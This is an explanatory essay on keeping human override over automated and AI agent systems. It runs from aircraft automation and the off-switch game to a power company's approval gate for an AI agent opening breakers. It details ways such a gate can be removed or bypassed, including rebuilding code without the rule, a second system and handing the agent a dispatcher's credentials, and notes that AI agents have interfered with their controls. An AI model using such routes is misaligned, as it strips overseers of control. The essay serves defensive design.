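The 737 MAX accidents were far worse. They involved MCAS, a Boeing system that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* (2019) records that Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157.

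Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor. On that aircraft the sensor was miscalibrated. The Phnom Penh Post reports that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training contained any information about MCAS.

Boeing had assumed, following official guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, citing the Seattle Times, reports that both crews took about eight seconds to respond. Boeing had also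 expected pilots to be able to counter MCAS by pulling back on the control column, but they needed to use cut-out switches. In a simulator, the column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations that the pilot hadn't countered.

Neither crew saved the aircraft, so these crashes are not simply evidence for human judgment. The pilots formally had the final say because they could switch MCAS off. But to use that power, they had to diagnose a fault in a system their training hadn't covered while it kept pushing the nose down. MCAS acted unless stopped, and the pilots who were supposed to stop it had too little time and information. A dispatcher who can override an agent but doesn't know what it is doing would be in much the same position.

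### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used game theory to work out when a machine does better by leaving the decision to a person. In their model, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much it would benefit the human. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off
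- switch itself off, which is worth zero

The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones. The robot therefore benefits from waiting even when it is highly confident, as long as it has some doubt about whether the action is good. A robot with no doubt gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human might make a mistake.

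Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

To cover the cases in between, they assume that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of waiting over the robot's next best choice is then:

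Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] measures how quickly, on average, that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because a person presses the off switch for a reason. The second is what it would expect to lose if the switch were pressed at random. The robot is better off waiting for the human when it is uncertain and the human's choices track the value of the action, but not when it is confident and the human's choices are close to random.

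Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too hesitant to be useful. An overconfident robot is more dangerous, though, because it is hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a follow-up in which the human first communicates a preference to the robot, reaches a similar result. It proves that if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. MCAS relied on one sensor and made no comparable allowance for that sensor being wrong.

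### How good does the human have to be?

As a simpler example, suppose a good action gains 10 points, a bad one loses 20, and the human misjudges both kinds at the same rate, *e*.

If 60% of the agent's proposals are good, acting on all of them loses an average of 2 points per proposal, so the company would do better to switch the agent off. Deferring to the human yields an average of 6 − 14*e* points, which is positive when *e* is below 43%, so even a rather poor reviewer is worth having.

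If 95% of the proposals are good, acting on all of them earns 8.5 points each. Deferring to a reviewer with error rate *e* earns 9.5 − 10.5*e*, which is better only while *e* is below 9.5%. Out of 100 proposals, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time stops 4.5 of the five bad ones, which saves 90 points, but also blocks 9.5 of the 95 good ones, which loses 95. Deferring is now worse even though the reviewer is as accurate as before, because there are fewer bad proposals to catch and more good ones to block by mistake.

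As agents improve, human approval can start to make outcomes worse, but whether it does depends heavily on the stakes. If a bad action loses 200 points instead of 20, an agent that is right 95% of the time loses an average of half a point per proposal when it acts alone, and deferring is the best choice until the human is wrong almost 49% of the time. The case for removing the human is therefore strongest for frequent actions whose mistakes do little harm, and much weaker for actions like opening a hospital's breaker.

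The delay caused by review can outweigh its benefit. In the example where 95% of proposals are good and a bad one loses 20 points, a perfect reviewer adds only one point per proposal, so waiting isn't worthwhile if the delay loses more than that on average. When a live wire is on the road, a delay of a few minutes could do much more harm.

The example also assumes that people err equally in both directions. A reviewer who approves everything blocks no actions, good or bad, so the review only delays what the agent would have done alone.

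### Comparing people with machines

The result of this calculation depends on the actual error rates. A US Air Force experiment in autumn 2025, called DASH-3, suggests that people can be surprisingly bad even at work similar to their own. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that AI tools from six companies competed with American, Canadian and British personnel at drawing up military plans, such as how to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The humans took about 19 minutes, and the Air Force judged 48% of their plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best AI tool. The tools were also up to 90% faster.

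The contest favoured the software. The organisers deliberately took the participants outside their normal training, put them under pressure and gave them about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing documents. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefing into a form its software could use, and the tool's score was the best of six, not the average. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Even so, the gap is large, and the conditions that hurt the humans' performance (stress, novelty and too much to read) are common in emergencies.

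People can also hold back a machine by interfering with it. In virtual war games run by the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, soldiers tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots. Breaking Defense reported that this slowed the machines' reactions and restricted their tactics. This suggests that unnecessary overrides can make machines less effective, though slower reactions don't prove that the soldiers' orders were worse than the machines' own decisions.

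Singh and Szajnfarber of George Washington University simulated several ways of dividing work between humans and AI in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*. An unmanned vehicle leads troops through a minefield while a drone scans each stretch of road. Either an AI system or a human expert then estimates whether the stretch is mined, which takes the AI system one minute and the human 30. The vehicle needs 20 minutes to cross a stretch, and another 40 if it meets a mine. In the combined arrangement, the human has five minutes to check the AI system's confidence and takes over any reading that is no better than chance.

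| Who reads the scans | Average time | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
| AI with a human approver | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
| Humans alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

The combination was about 26 minutes slower than AI alone and avoided every mine. (One chart shows humans alone finishing in 137 minutes, which would still be slower than the combination.) But the humans in this study were simulated too, and the researchers assumed they were slow and dependable. A tired human expert might do worse.

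The later version, Singh and Szajnfarber's *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025), tested a wider range of arrangements and better shows how fragile such comparisons are. In one arrangement, the AI system overrules the human if it disagrees and is at least ten percentage points more confident. In another, a human may veto the AI system's choice of road but doesn't have to act. Changing the arrangement changed the results significantly even when the capabilities of the humans and the AI system stayed the same. Enlarging the map without making the mines denser also greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others. Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, adds that some arrangements were sensitive to how much the humans and the AI system trusted each other. A company therefore can't find the best arrangement by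 measuring its dispatchers and its agent separately and choosing whichever performs better.

### Machine-speed defence and lost links

Military writers press the reliability argument hardest, because a person who reacts too slowly may be killed. The US Army's C-RAM system detects and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A person certifies the target but has very little time to do so. A former operator quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) said that the job "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to". In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told the Senate that the armed forces had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop so that they could act "at the speed of relevance".

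The case for automatic fire is good here for much the same reasons as with Auto GCAS. The target is a projectile already in flight, doing nothing will probably get people killed, and the machine has only a narrow decision to make. The case is much weaker for a system that chooses which vehicle to attack.

A drone that must wait for human approval can't attack if an enemy jams its radio, so the enemy in effect gains a veto. If the drone carries on without approval, it can still attack while jammed, but its commander can't call it off, even after learning that the target is a bus full of civilians.

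Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, proposes that the system should wait for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. An enforcement point outside the AI model would check for the authorisation. The target would determine how much the system could do alone. It could reposition itself or collect more sensor data without authorisation, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. A drone built this way couldn't fire after losing its communications link, but it could continue surveillance.

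That seems right for attacks, where a missed opportunity is usually less bad than a massacre. It is wrong for C-RAM, because an incoming mortar round will still land if the defence stops firing. The network company could face the same problem if the storm cuts the line between the control room and the substation as well as bringing down the wire. If the controller needs the dispatcher's signature, the agent then can't open the breaker. The company has to choose in advance which failure it would rather risk, and it could reasonably choose differently for the line that feeds the hospital than for one that feeds only warehouses.

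In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) suggest making the level of autonomy adjustable, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more machine autonomy when time is short. This helps in most situations but, like Flores Montano's guidance, doesn't settle what to do when an action is both risky and urgent.

### Judgment at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in another article for the Modern War Institute. He thinks last-minute human intervention gets less dependable as the stakes rise, whereas many people think that is when a human in the loop matters more. His reasons are that time is shorter, information is poorer and the operator is under more stress.

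In the article's main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that may be carrying explosives or ordinary shopping. Any way of deciding will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes kill innocent people, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Santoro argues that commanders should settle the balance between these errors beforehand, in line with military doctrine and the law, and build it into the system, rather than leave a frightened soldier to set it afresh for each van. People would still supervise, but they would look for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision.

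One objection is that soldiers notice things that no one could write down, such as a van moving oddly for that street at that hour. Santoro replies that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle use them too. Another objection is that every battle is different, so no model can have enough examples to learn from. Santoro answers that new situations are hard for people too, and that a stressed operator has no obvious advantage over a well-designed system. DASH-3 gives this some support.

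The argument assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. The captain of Flight 72 had more, or at least made better use of it, by checking one set of instruments against another. A dispatcher may be on the phone to a police officer standing next to the wire, or may know that the hospital's generator failed its test that morning. So whether a person has an independent source of information matters more than whether people or machines are better in general. A person who has one can be worth consulting even if the agent is more accurate on average, while one who sees only the agent's summary probably adds very little.

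Santoro is also persuasive that someone has to choose the balance of errors, and that a quiet office is a better place to do it than a battlefield. But that doesn't rule out giving someone a veto afterwards. The designers of Flight 72's filter also worked without the pressure of an emergency, and their peer reviews, tests and simulations all missed the flaw.

### New situations

The main reply to the reliability view is that people measure reliability on past cases, while authority matters most in new ones. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that Flight 72 was the only known case, in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, of the flaw pushing an aircraft's nose down. Before that flight, the A330's record on this point would have looked perfect. The fault in the air data unit was even rarer, with three known occurrences in 128 million hours of operation.

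Those figures can also support keeping the limits. One dangerous failure in 28 million hours is an excellent record, and the same limits may have prevented many accidents. Airbus redesigned the filter and kept the limits, which was surely sensible.

AI agents don't have a record like that. If an agent makes 300 decisions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%, assuming the cases are independent and typical of future ones. A network company with 30 critical breakers, each of which the agent opens twice a year, would need five years to collect 300 decisions. By then the company would probably have replaced the underlying model several times, and the count should arguably restart each time.

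The direction of the company's error also matters. Suppose it believes that 95% of the agent's proposals are good, and its dispatchers misjudge 15% of them. With the original payoffs, letting the agent act alone should gain the company about 0.6 points per proposal compared with deferring to the dispatchers. But if an unusual storm reduces the share of good proposals to 60%, the company loses 5.9 points per proposal by the same comparison. Removing the human would be worthwhile only if such conditions made up less than about 9% of the agent's decisions. This assumes that the dispatchers are no worse in the storm than on an ordinary day, and the experience of the 737 MAX crews is a reason to doubt it.

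### Responsibility

Another objection would remain even if the agent were more reliable in every situation. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by DiNapoli, says that "decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans" because it is humans who apply the law and must obey it. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, argues that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is accountable for it and has had enough time to deliberate. On this view, a more accurate weapon would still need a person to answer for the deaths it causes.

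Santoro replies that the armed forces already distinguish between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and can apply the same distinctions to the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more to blame than one who followed proper procedures. This is reasonable in principle, but the precedents aren't encouraging.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and later charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. US safety investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to DiNapoli, nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system has faced known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish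 calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for its faults.

The *McCain* case is awkward for both sides. It suggests that responsibility doesn't move to the designers just because they made the important decisions. But keeping a person at the controls didn't put responsibility in the right place either, and a dispatcher with two seconds to approve an agent's command could easily become the next crumple zone. If the network company wanted to let its agent open the hospital's breaker alone, it could at least have a named director sign a statement beforehand of how likely a live wire must be for the agent to cut the hospital off. Otherwise, if a patient died, the blame would probably fall on whoever was at the control desk that night.

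## What it takes to disable an override at each level of the system

If the network company keeps the rule requiring the dispatcher's approval, the rule's value depends on how hard it is to remove. It could be anything from a line in a settings file to a switch wired into the breaker's circuit. The table below ranks six places to put the rule by how long it takes to remove by the ordinary route. The times are rough estimates for this company on the night of the storm.

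| Where the rule is | Who can remove it | How many people must agree | Time needed | Trace left | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime flag | The shift manager | One | Under a minute | A line in the company's own log | Change the setting back, if anyone remembers |
| Administrator policy | The IT administrator on call | Two, counting the manager who rings | Ten minutes | A phone record and a log entry in another department | The administrator reverses the change |
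| Source code | An engineer who can build and install the software | One, or two if the company enforces code review | A few hours | A change in the code's history, unless the engineer used a private copy | Reinstall the old version |
| Hardware interlock | A technician with keys to the substation | Two, counting the manager who gives the order | Half a day, with the drive | A bypass wire and a broken seal | Another visit, then a test |
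| Signed build | The supplier's release staff | Three or more, in two organisations | A week or more | A request in the supplier's files and a new signed version | Install a signed version that has the rule |
| Attestation tied to credentials | The supplier, and whoever keeps the list of approved builds | Four or more, in two or three organisations | Weeks | An entry in a list that outsiders can read | Strike the build off the list |

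The hardware interlock here is a key switch in the circuit that carries the agent's opening command. No current can flow until somebody turns the key. Software can't turn a key, so against the agent the interlock belongs at the bottom of the table, as the hardest to remove, which is where many engineers would put it. It is weaker against the company, because one technician can bridge the switch with a short piece of wire, much as factory workers bridge the guards on machines.

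The same technician could run a wire around the signed controller, so disabling the override in the last two rows takes weeks only if that bypass is difficult too. One remedy is to put the check inside the breaker's mechanism, so that bypassing it means taking the breaker apart. The storm is also a practical deterrent, because a technician who drives out that night to defeat the interlock can't deal with the fallen wire at the same time.

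### Is rebuilding from source a strong barrier?

*Supervisory Primacy* proposes that evaluators check whether someone can disable a safeguard while the system is running or must rebuild the software from source. The paper treats the need for a rebuild as a pass but does not estimate what a rebuild would require.

A company that holds the code can probably disable the override with very little work. The approval rule may be a single condition that makes the program refuse any command without an approval attached. An engineer has to find that condition, delete it, compile the program and install the result. Compiling usually takes one command. Finding the right lines in a large, unfamiliar program and changing them without breaking something else used to be the slow part, but a coding agent can now do most of that work. If an automated test fails because the approval rule is gone, the engineer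 can delete the test too.

The company also has to build a version without the rule only once. An engineer can keep that version on a disk, and swapping it in during the next storm takes about as long as restarting the program. From then on, the rule is not much harder to disable than one controlled by a runtime flag.

Keeping the source code from the operator makes it harder to disable the override, but a skilled engineer can sometimes patch the compiled program directly. Withholding the code wouldn't be an option for Flores Montano's own design, because he has published a reference implementation that anyone can download.

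Requiring a rebuild to disable the override is still better than using a flag in some ways. Nobody can disable the override by clicking the wrong box, and a rebuild takes skill and enough time for a manager's impatience to pass. But if the operator has the code and every other component accepts whatever the operator builds, the requirement mostly stops people who aren't trying very hard. To stop a determined company, a later component has to reject the altered version.

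### How the controller refuses an altered build

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The supplier signs with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. At the hospital's substation, this could work as follows:

1. The supplier computes a fingerprint of the finished software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it.
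2. The controller's chip holds the supplier's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. When the controller starts, a small permanent program checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. If a check fails, the controller doesn't start. This is called secure boot.
3. The gate that shows proposals to the dispatcher runs on a server in the control room, so the controller needs evidence of what that server is running. As the server starts, a security chip inside it records the fingerprint of each program it loads.
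4. The controller sends the server a random number. The security chip signs this number together with the fingerprints, using a key that can't leave the chip. This is the attestation. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old attestation as a new one.
5. The controller compares the fingerprints with its list of approved builds. If they match, it issues a credential that lasts ten minutes, and it refuses any opening command that arrives without a valid one.

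If an engineer deletes the approval rule from the gate and rebuilds it, the server will still run the new version. But the new version's fingerprint isn't on the list, so the controller issues no new credential, and within ten minutes the agent can no longer open the breaker.

The controller requires attestation as well as the dispatcher's signature because dispatchers rely on the screen to know what they are signing. An altered gate could display breaker 14 but submit a command for breaker 41 to be signed. Attestation provides some assurance that the command on the screen matches the one being signed.

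If the company's engineers can edit the list of approved builds, they can add their altered version to it, and the check protects the override no better than a runtime flag would. The same is true if the controller accepts any version the supplier ever signed, because somebody will have kept a release from before the rule existed or a test version without it. The usual remedy is a counter in the chip that only goes up, so that the controller refuses anything older than the version it last ran.

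The fingerprint also detects changes only to what it covers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, mentions one of the firm's own attacks on machine-learning software, which swaps a model's weights as the model loads. In the control room, the equivalent of the weights would be the list of breakers that the gate treats as routine. If the security chip measures the program but not the list, the shift manager can edit the list and the attestation will still match.

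With strict checking, a dead security chip or an expired certificate would lock the agent out in the middle of the storm. This is tolerable if dispatchers can open the breaker without going through the gate, because in an emergency the company needs somebody to be able to open it but rarely needs the agent to be able to do so alone. This argument gets weaker as the company cuts staff, since a single dispatcher may not be able to handle sixty faults by hand.

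### Servers that administrators cannot get into

Apple has built a large system of this kind. Its Private Cloud Compute servers run AI models too big for an iPhone and are meant to keep users' data from everyone else, including Apple's staff. Apple's aim was privacy, but it had to solve the same problem as the network company, which was how to restrain the people who run the machines.

Administrators of a cloud service can usually log in with sweeping powers during an outage, which engineers call break-glass access. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company removed this access because it is exceptionally difficult to limit what someone does while using it. The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose log, and only measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it,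 and nobody can load more while it is running. These restrictions stay in place during a severe outage.

The user's phone enforces much of this. It encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches a release in a public log can read it. If an administrator managed to install altered software on a server, no iPhone would send anything to that server.

Apple also tries to make physical tampering harder. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Trail of Bits, which has no obvious reason to favour Apple, called the design "far better than many other existing designs", though it also found flaws.

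The design restrains Apple's administrators much more than the company itself. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the system to Google's data centres in 2026. For components there that could leak data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust (the hardware used to verify everything else) from independent vendors, so that compromising one vendor isn't enough to defeat it. But Apple devices still trust any software Apple approves. If Apple's management wanted a version that kept users' data, its release staff could sign one and add it to the log.

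They couldn't do so in secret for long, because nobody can remove a log entry without being detected. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a bad version might run for weeks before outsiders could examine it.

The network company could copy most of this, but Apple's check works because the phones that perform it belong to other people. The substation controller belongs to the same company as the gate it checks, so the director can order someone to replace it. For comparable protection, the company would have to let an outsider own the controller or keep the list of approved builds. One candidate is the hospital, which has the most to lose if that breaker opens by mistake.

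Apple can also do without break-glass access more easily than a power company can. If one of Apple's servers fails, a user's request can go to another, but the hospital's line has only one breaker.

### Splitting the signing key

Several organisations can share the signing key, just as they can share an outside stop. For example, the network company, the supplier, the regulator, the hospital and a neighbouring network company could each hold a share, and any three together could sign a new build.

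The mathematics is neat. The secret is the height at which a certain parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder has one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out the secret. Infinitely many parabolas pass through two points, so two holders can't. (Real systems use a kind of arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that two points reveal nothing at all.)

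Suppose the director asks all five to approve a version without the rule, and each gives way with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least three give way is:

P = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If *p* is 0.1, the three terms are 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, so the request succeeds about 0.9% of the time. A single holder with the whole key would give way 10% of the time, so splitting the key cuts the risk to less than a tenth of that.

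Suppose the storm has blacked out half the city. Ministers are calling the regulator, the supplier's biggest customer is furious, and every holder has heard that the approval rule is slowing down repairs. If this pressure raises each holder's probability of agreeing to 0.5, the request succeeds half the time, as often as it would if only one holder had to agree.

Such crises account for most of the total risk even if they are rare. If one request in twenty comes during a crisis, the overall chance of success is 3.3%, and about three-quarters of that comes from the crisis. A company that tested its key holders only on quiet days would greatly underestimate the risk.

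As with a shared stop, requiring more keys makes misuse rarer but emergencies harder. The last column again assumes that each holder is reachable 95% of the time, and shows how often enough of them could sign an urgent repair:

| Keys needed, out of five | Removal succeeds, ordinary day | Removal succeeds, crisis | Enough holders reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.9% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 19% | 98% |
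| Five | 0.001% | 3% | 77% |

Requiring four of five holders looks like the best compromise for this breaker, but choosing holders whom a crisis pushes in different directions may matter more. A blackout makes the network company more eager to drop the approval rule, but it could make the hospital more determined to keep it.

*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes an example of the problem in the last column. An international association of cryptographers split the key to its election results among three trustees and required all three parts, to stop two trustees from colluding. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could ever read the results, and the association decided to rerun the election with any two of the three parts sufficient. If the network company required all five keys and lost one, nobody could sign a repair to the gate again, and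 the company would have to replace the controllers.

The internet's domain name system, which turns names into addresses, depends on one signing key for its protection against forged answers. IANA, which manages the internet's central registries, requires three of seven officers to activate the device that holds this key, under its *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8*. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to the ones that run the root. Two more people have to open the safes, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the outside representatives.

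Under the formula, three of seven is easier to obtain than three of five, with a 2.6% chance on an ordinary day and a 77% chance in the crisis. The safes and the public ceremony make up for some of that. But the arrangement suits work that people can schedule. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four ceremonies a year, each typically approving three months of working keys. A power company whose gate had started rejecting valid approvals couldn't wait for the next quarter's ceremony.

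### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has tried to make unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons physically difficult since around 1960. One method is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) recorded President Kennedy's decision to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

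The early weapon locks had the same weakness as the key switch at the substation, because a technician could have wired around them. Designers responded by burying the lock deep inside the weapon and making later models permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass, so that it had to go back to the factory. Disabling a breaker this way wouldn't be safe, because it has to keep working. The closest substitute is probably a controller that erases its own keys when somebody opens the case, which locks the agent out and leaves the dispatchers in control of the breaker.

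After the Soviet Union broke up, weapons with such locks remained in Ukraine while Russia held the codes. Time reported that senior Russian officers estimated Ukraine would need six months to a year to break the codes. The officers had an interest in raising the alarm, but even their estimate left diplomats months to negotiate. It was never tested, because Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons.

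The best-known case of an ineffective nuclear lock involves Minuteman, the long-range missile that the US Air Force keeps in underground silos. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command installed the locks but set them all to 00000000. Crews had to confirm, as part of their launch checklist, that no other digits had been dialled in. According to Blair, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with an authorised one. Robert McNamara, who had ensured that the locks were installed when he was defence secretary, told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

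The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 revision of a technical manual states that the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for dialling in a different code, whereas the 1978 version did, which suggests that the zeros were the actual code and not just the switches' resting position. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 also describes a project to prevent unauthorised launches by "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres, which implies that the crews had it until then.

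Blair's case is much stronger. The denial may be literally true in that nobody ever enabled a Minuteman to fire it in a war, but the documents strongly suggest that the crews already had everything they needed to open the lock.

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, makes the fair point that a permissive action link is inside the weapon, whereas the Minuteman code belonged to a separate system that controlled the launch. The links were meant mainly to keep weapons in Europe from unreliable allies and advancing Soviet troops, not to restrain American launch officers. So the zeros are not evidence that anyone disabled the lock in a warhead. Bellovin, a security researcher, wasn't particularly surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon worried about locks that might fail in a war.

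Before 1977, the Minuteman was protected by the two-person rule, which required two qualified people to be present whenever anyone was near the weapons or their controls. To launch, both officers had to turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach, and a crew in another launch centre had to do the same. Yet Blair says that crew members routinely slept on duty, which broke the rule without any change to the equipment, and that the Air Force tolerated it.

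The lock also finally came into use because it gave the military something it wanted. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep during a shift. To compensate for having one fewer officer on watch, it removed the code from the launch centres and sent it with the launch order instead. The armed forces had earlier accepted the links in Europe because locked weapons could safely be placed closer to the front.

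The table's row for hardware therefore holds only if the codes and keys are kept secure. The Minuteman lock was a physical device in a guarded bunker, but getting past it took no effort because everyone knew the combination. The breaker's controller would be just as easy to get past if dispatchers left the smart card that holds their signing key in the reader all year, with the PIN on a sticky note, and neither secure boot nor attestation would detect the problem.

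### Routes that leave the gate in place

A company that wants to avoid the gate may not need to remove it. The company has at least three other options, some of them cheaper than anything in the lower half of the table.

One way to disable the override is through the update channel. The supplier must be able to send new signed software to the controllers to fix faults, but the same channel can deliver a version without the approval rule to every substation overnight. This might happen because a large customer asked for it, a thief stole the signing key, or a programmer made a mistake. Splitting the key helps protect against theft and customer pressure. A compulsory delay between signing and installation would help in all three cases by giving outsiders time to object, but it would also delay urgent repairs.

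The company can also leave the gate intact and do the work through a second system, perhaps by connecting a new agent to the old remote-switching software that it kept as a backup. Because nobody has tampered with the gate, its seals are unbroken and every attestation matches, but its log gets shorter. Comparing the breaker's own count of openings with the records of everything known to open it can catch this. If the breaker's counter shows 60 openings in a year, and the gate's log, the relays' records and the dispatchers' manual operations account for only 41, then something else opened it 19 times.

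The easiest way to disable the override is to give the agent a person's credentials. A dispatcher who is tired of confirming switching plans could let the agent use the dispatcher's account, and the controller would then receive commands with a valid human signature. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) also proposes that authority should never grow as it passes down the chain, but that rule doesn't help here, because the dispatcher does have the authority to open the breaker. Whoever holds the power to approve must be unable to delegate it to the agent.

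An agent may also use access that people didn't mean it to have. Sharma and Shah point out that a harmless-sounding request to investigate a failure may lead an agent to read files, use credentials and change configurations. AI agents have interfered with the controls on them, so the gate must be outside anything they have permission to change.

The simplest way to protect the dispatcher's signature is a card that signs each command only after someone presses a button on it. An agent with the dispatcher's password, account and computer still can't press the button. But the dispatcher may get into the habit of pressing it whenever the card's light comes on.

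## What operators do to safeguards under pressure

Few figures exist on how often people disable safeguards. According to *Administrative Controls and Operational Practices*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote after the Chernobyl disaster, the extent of procedure violations at American nuclear plants was "basically unknown". More is known about factory machinery, because Germany's statutory accident insurers have twice asked safety experts about disabled safeguards.

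Many machines have a switch that stops the moving parts when someone opens the door. In a common design, the switch detects a metal tongue fixed to the door, so a worker who pushes a spare tongue into the switch can run the machine with the door open. Engineers call this defeating a safeguard, which means making a protective device ineffective by bridging, removing or disabling it.

### Two German surveys

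Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, used two questionnaires to find out how common bypassing was. Safety experts, mostly at the insurers' training centres, filled in a short one asking for general estimates. In the 940 replies, reported in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), the experts estimated on average that workers in metalworking companies had defeated 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily.

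Inspectors completed the longer questionnaire when they found a defeated device or somebody pointed one out, and they also asked the machine's operator about it. They documented 202 cases. These cases can't show how common defeating is, because inspectors recorded only the machines where it had happened, so the 37% figure is an informed guess.

A newer survey, which the insurers' umbrella organisation ran from 2020 to 2022, also rests on estimates. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports the answers of 839 people, just under 70% of them safety professionals. They heard about the survey at trade fairs and seminars, in journals or through social media, so people who worried about the problem may have been more likely to reply. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. Individual estimates varied widely.

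This is lower than the earlier 37%, but that figure was for devices in metalworking, and the newer one is for machines in every industry. In wood and metal companies alone, the newer estimate was 39.6% of machines. A machine counts if just one of its devices is defeated, so even this figure doesn't show whether metalworkers have become more careful. Of the respondents, 57% thought the problem had shrunk over the previous decade.

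### Why workers do it

In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards. About half named setting up a machine, and about half named repairs. All these tasks involve watching the machine closely while it moves, which a closed door prevents. According to DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, the 2006 study found that maintenance on some machines was impossible without a bypass. The study also found that operators significantly underestimated the extra danger, could work faster with the device defeated, and in many cases faced no consequences for defeating it.

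Managers often know. In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents said that someone in their company, or in one they supervised, had defeated a safeguard with a superior's knowledge, and only 16.9% could definitely say that this hadn't happened. (This means that it had happened at least once, not that managers knew about half of all cases.) DGUV compared companies where managers tolerated the practice, at least in some circumstances, with those where they didn't:

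| Respondents' reports | Managers tolerate it | Managers don't |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
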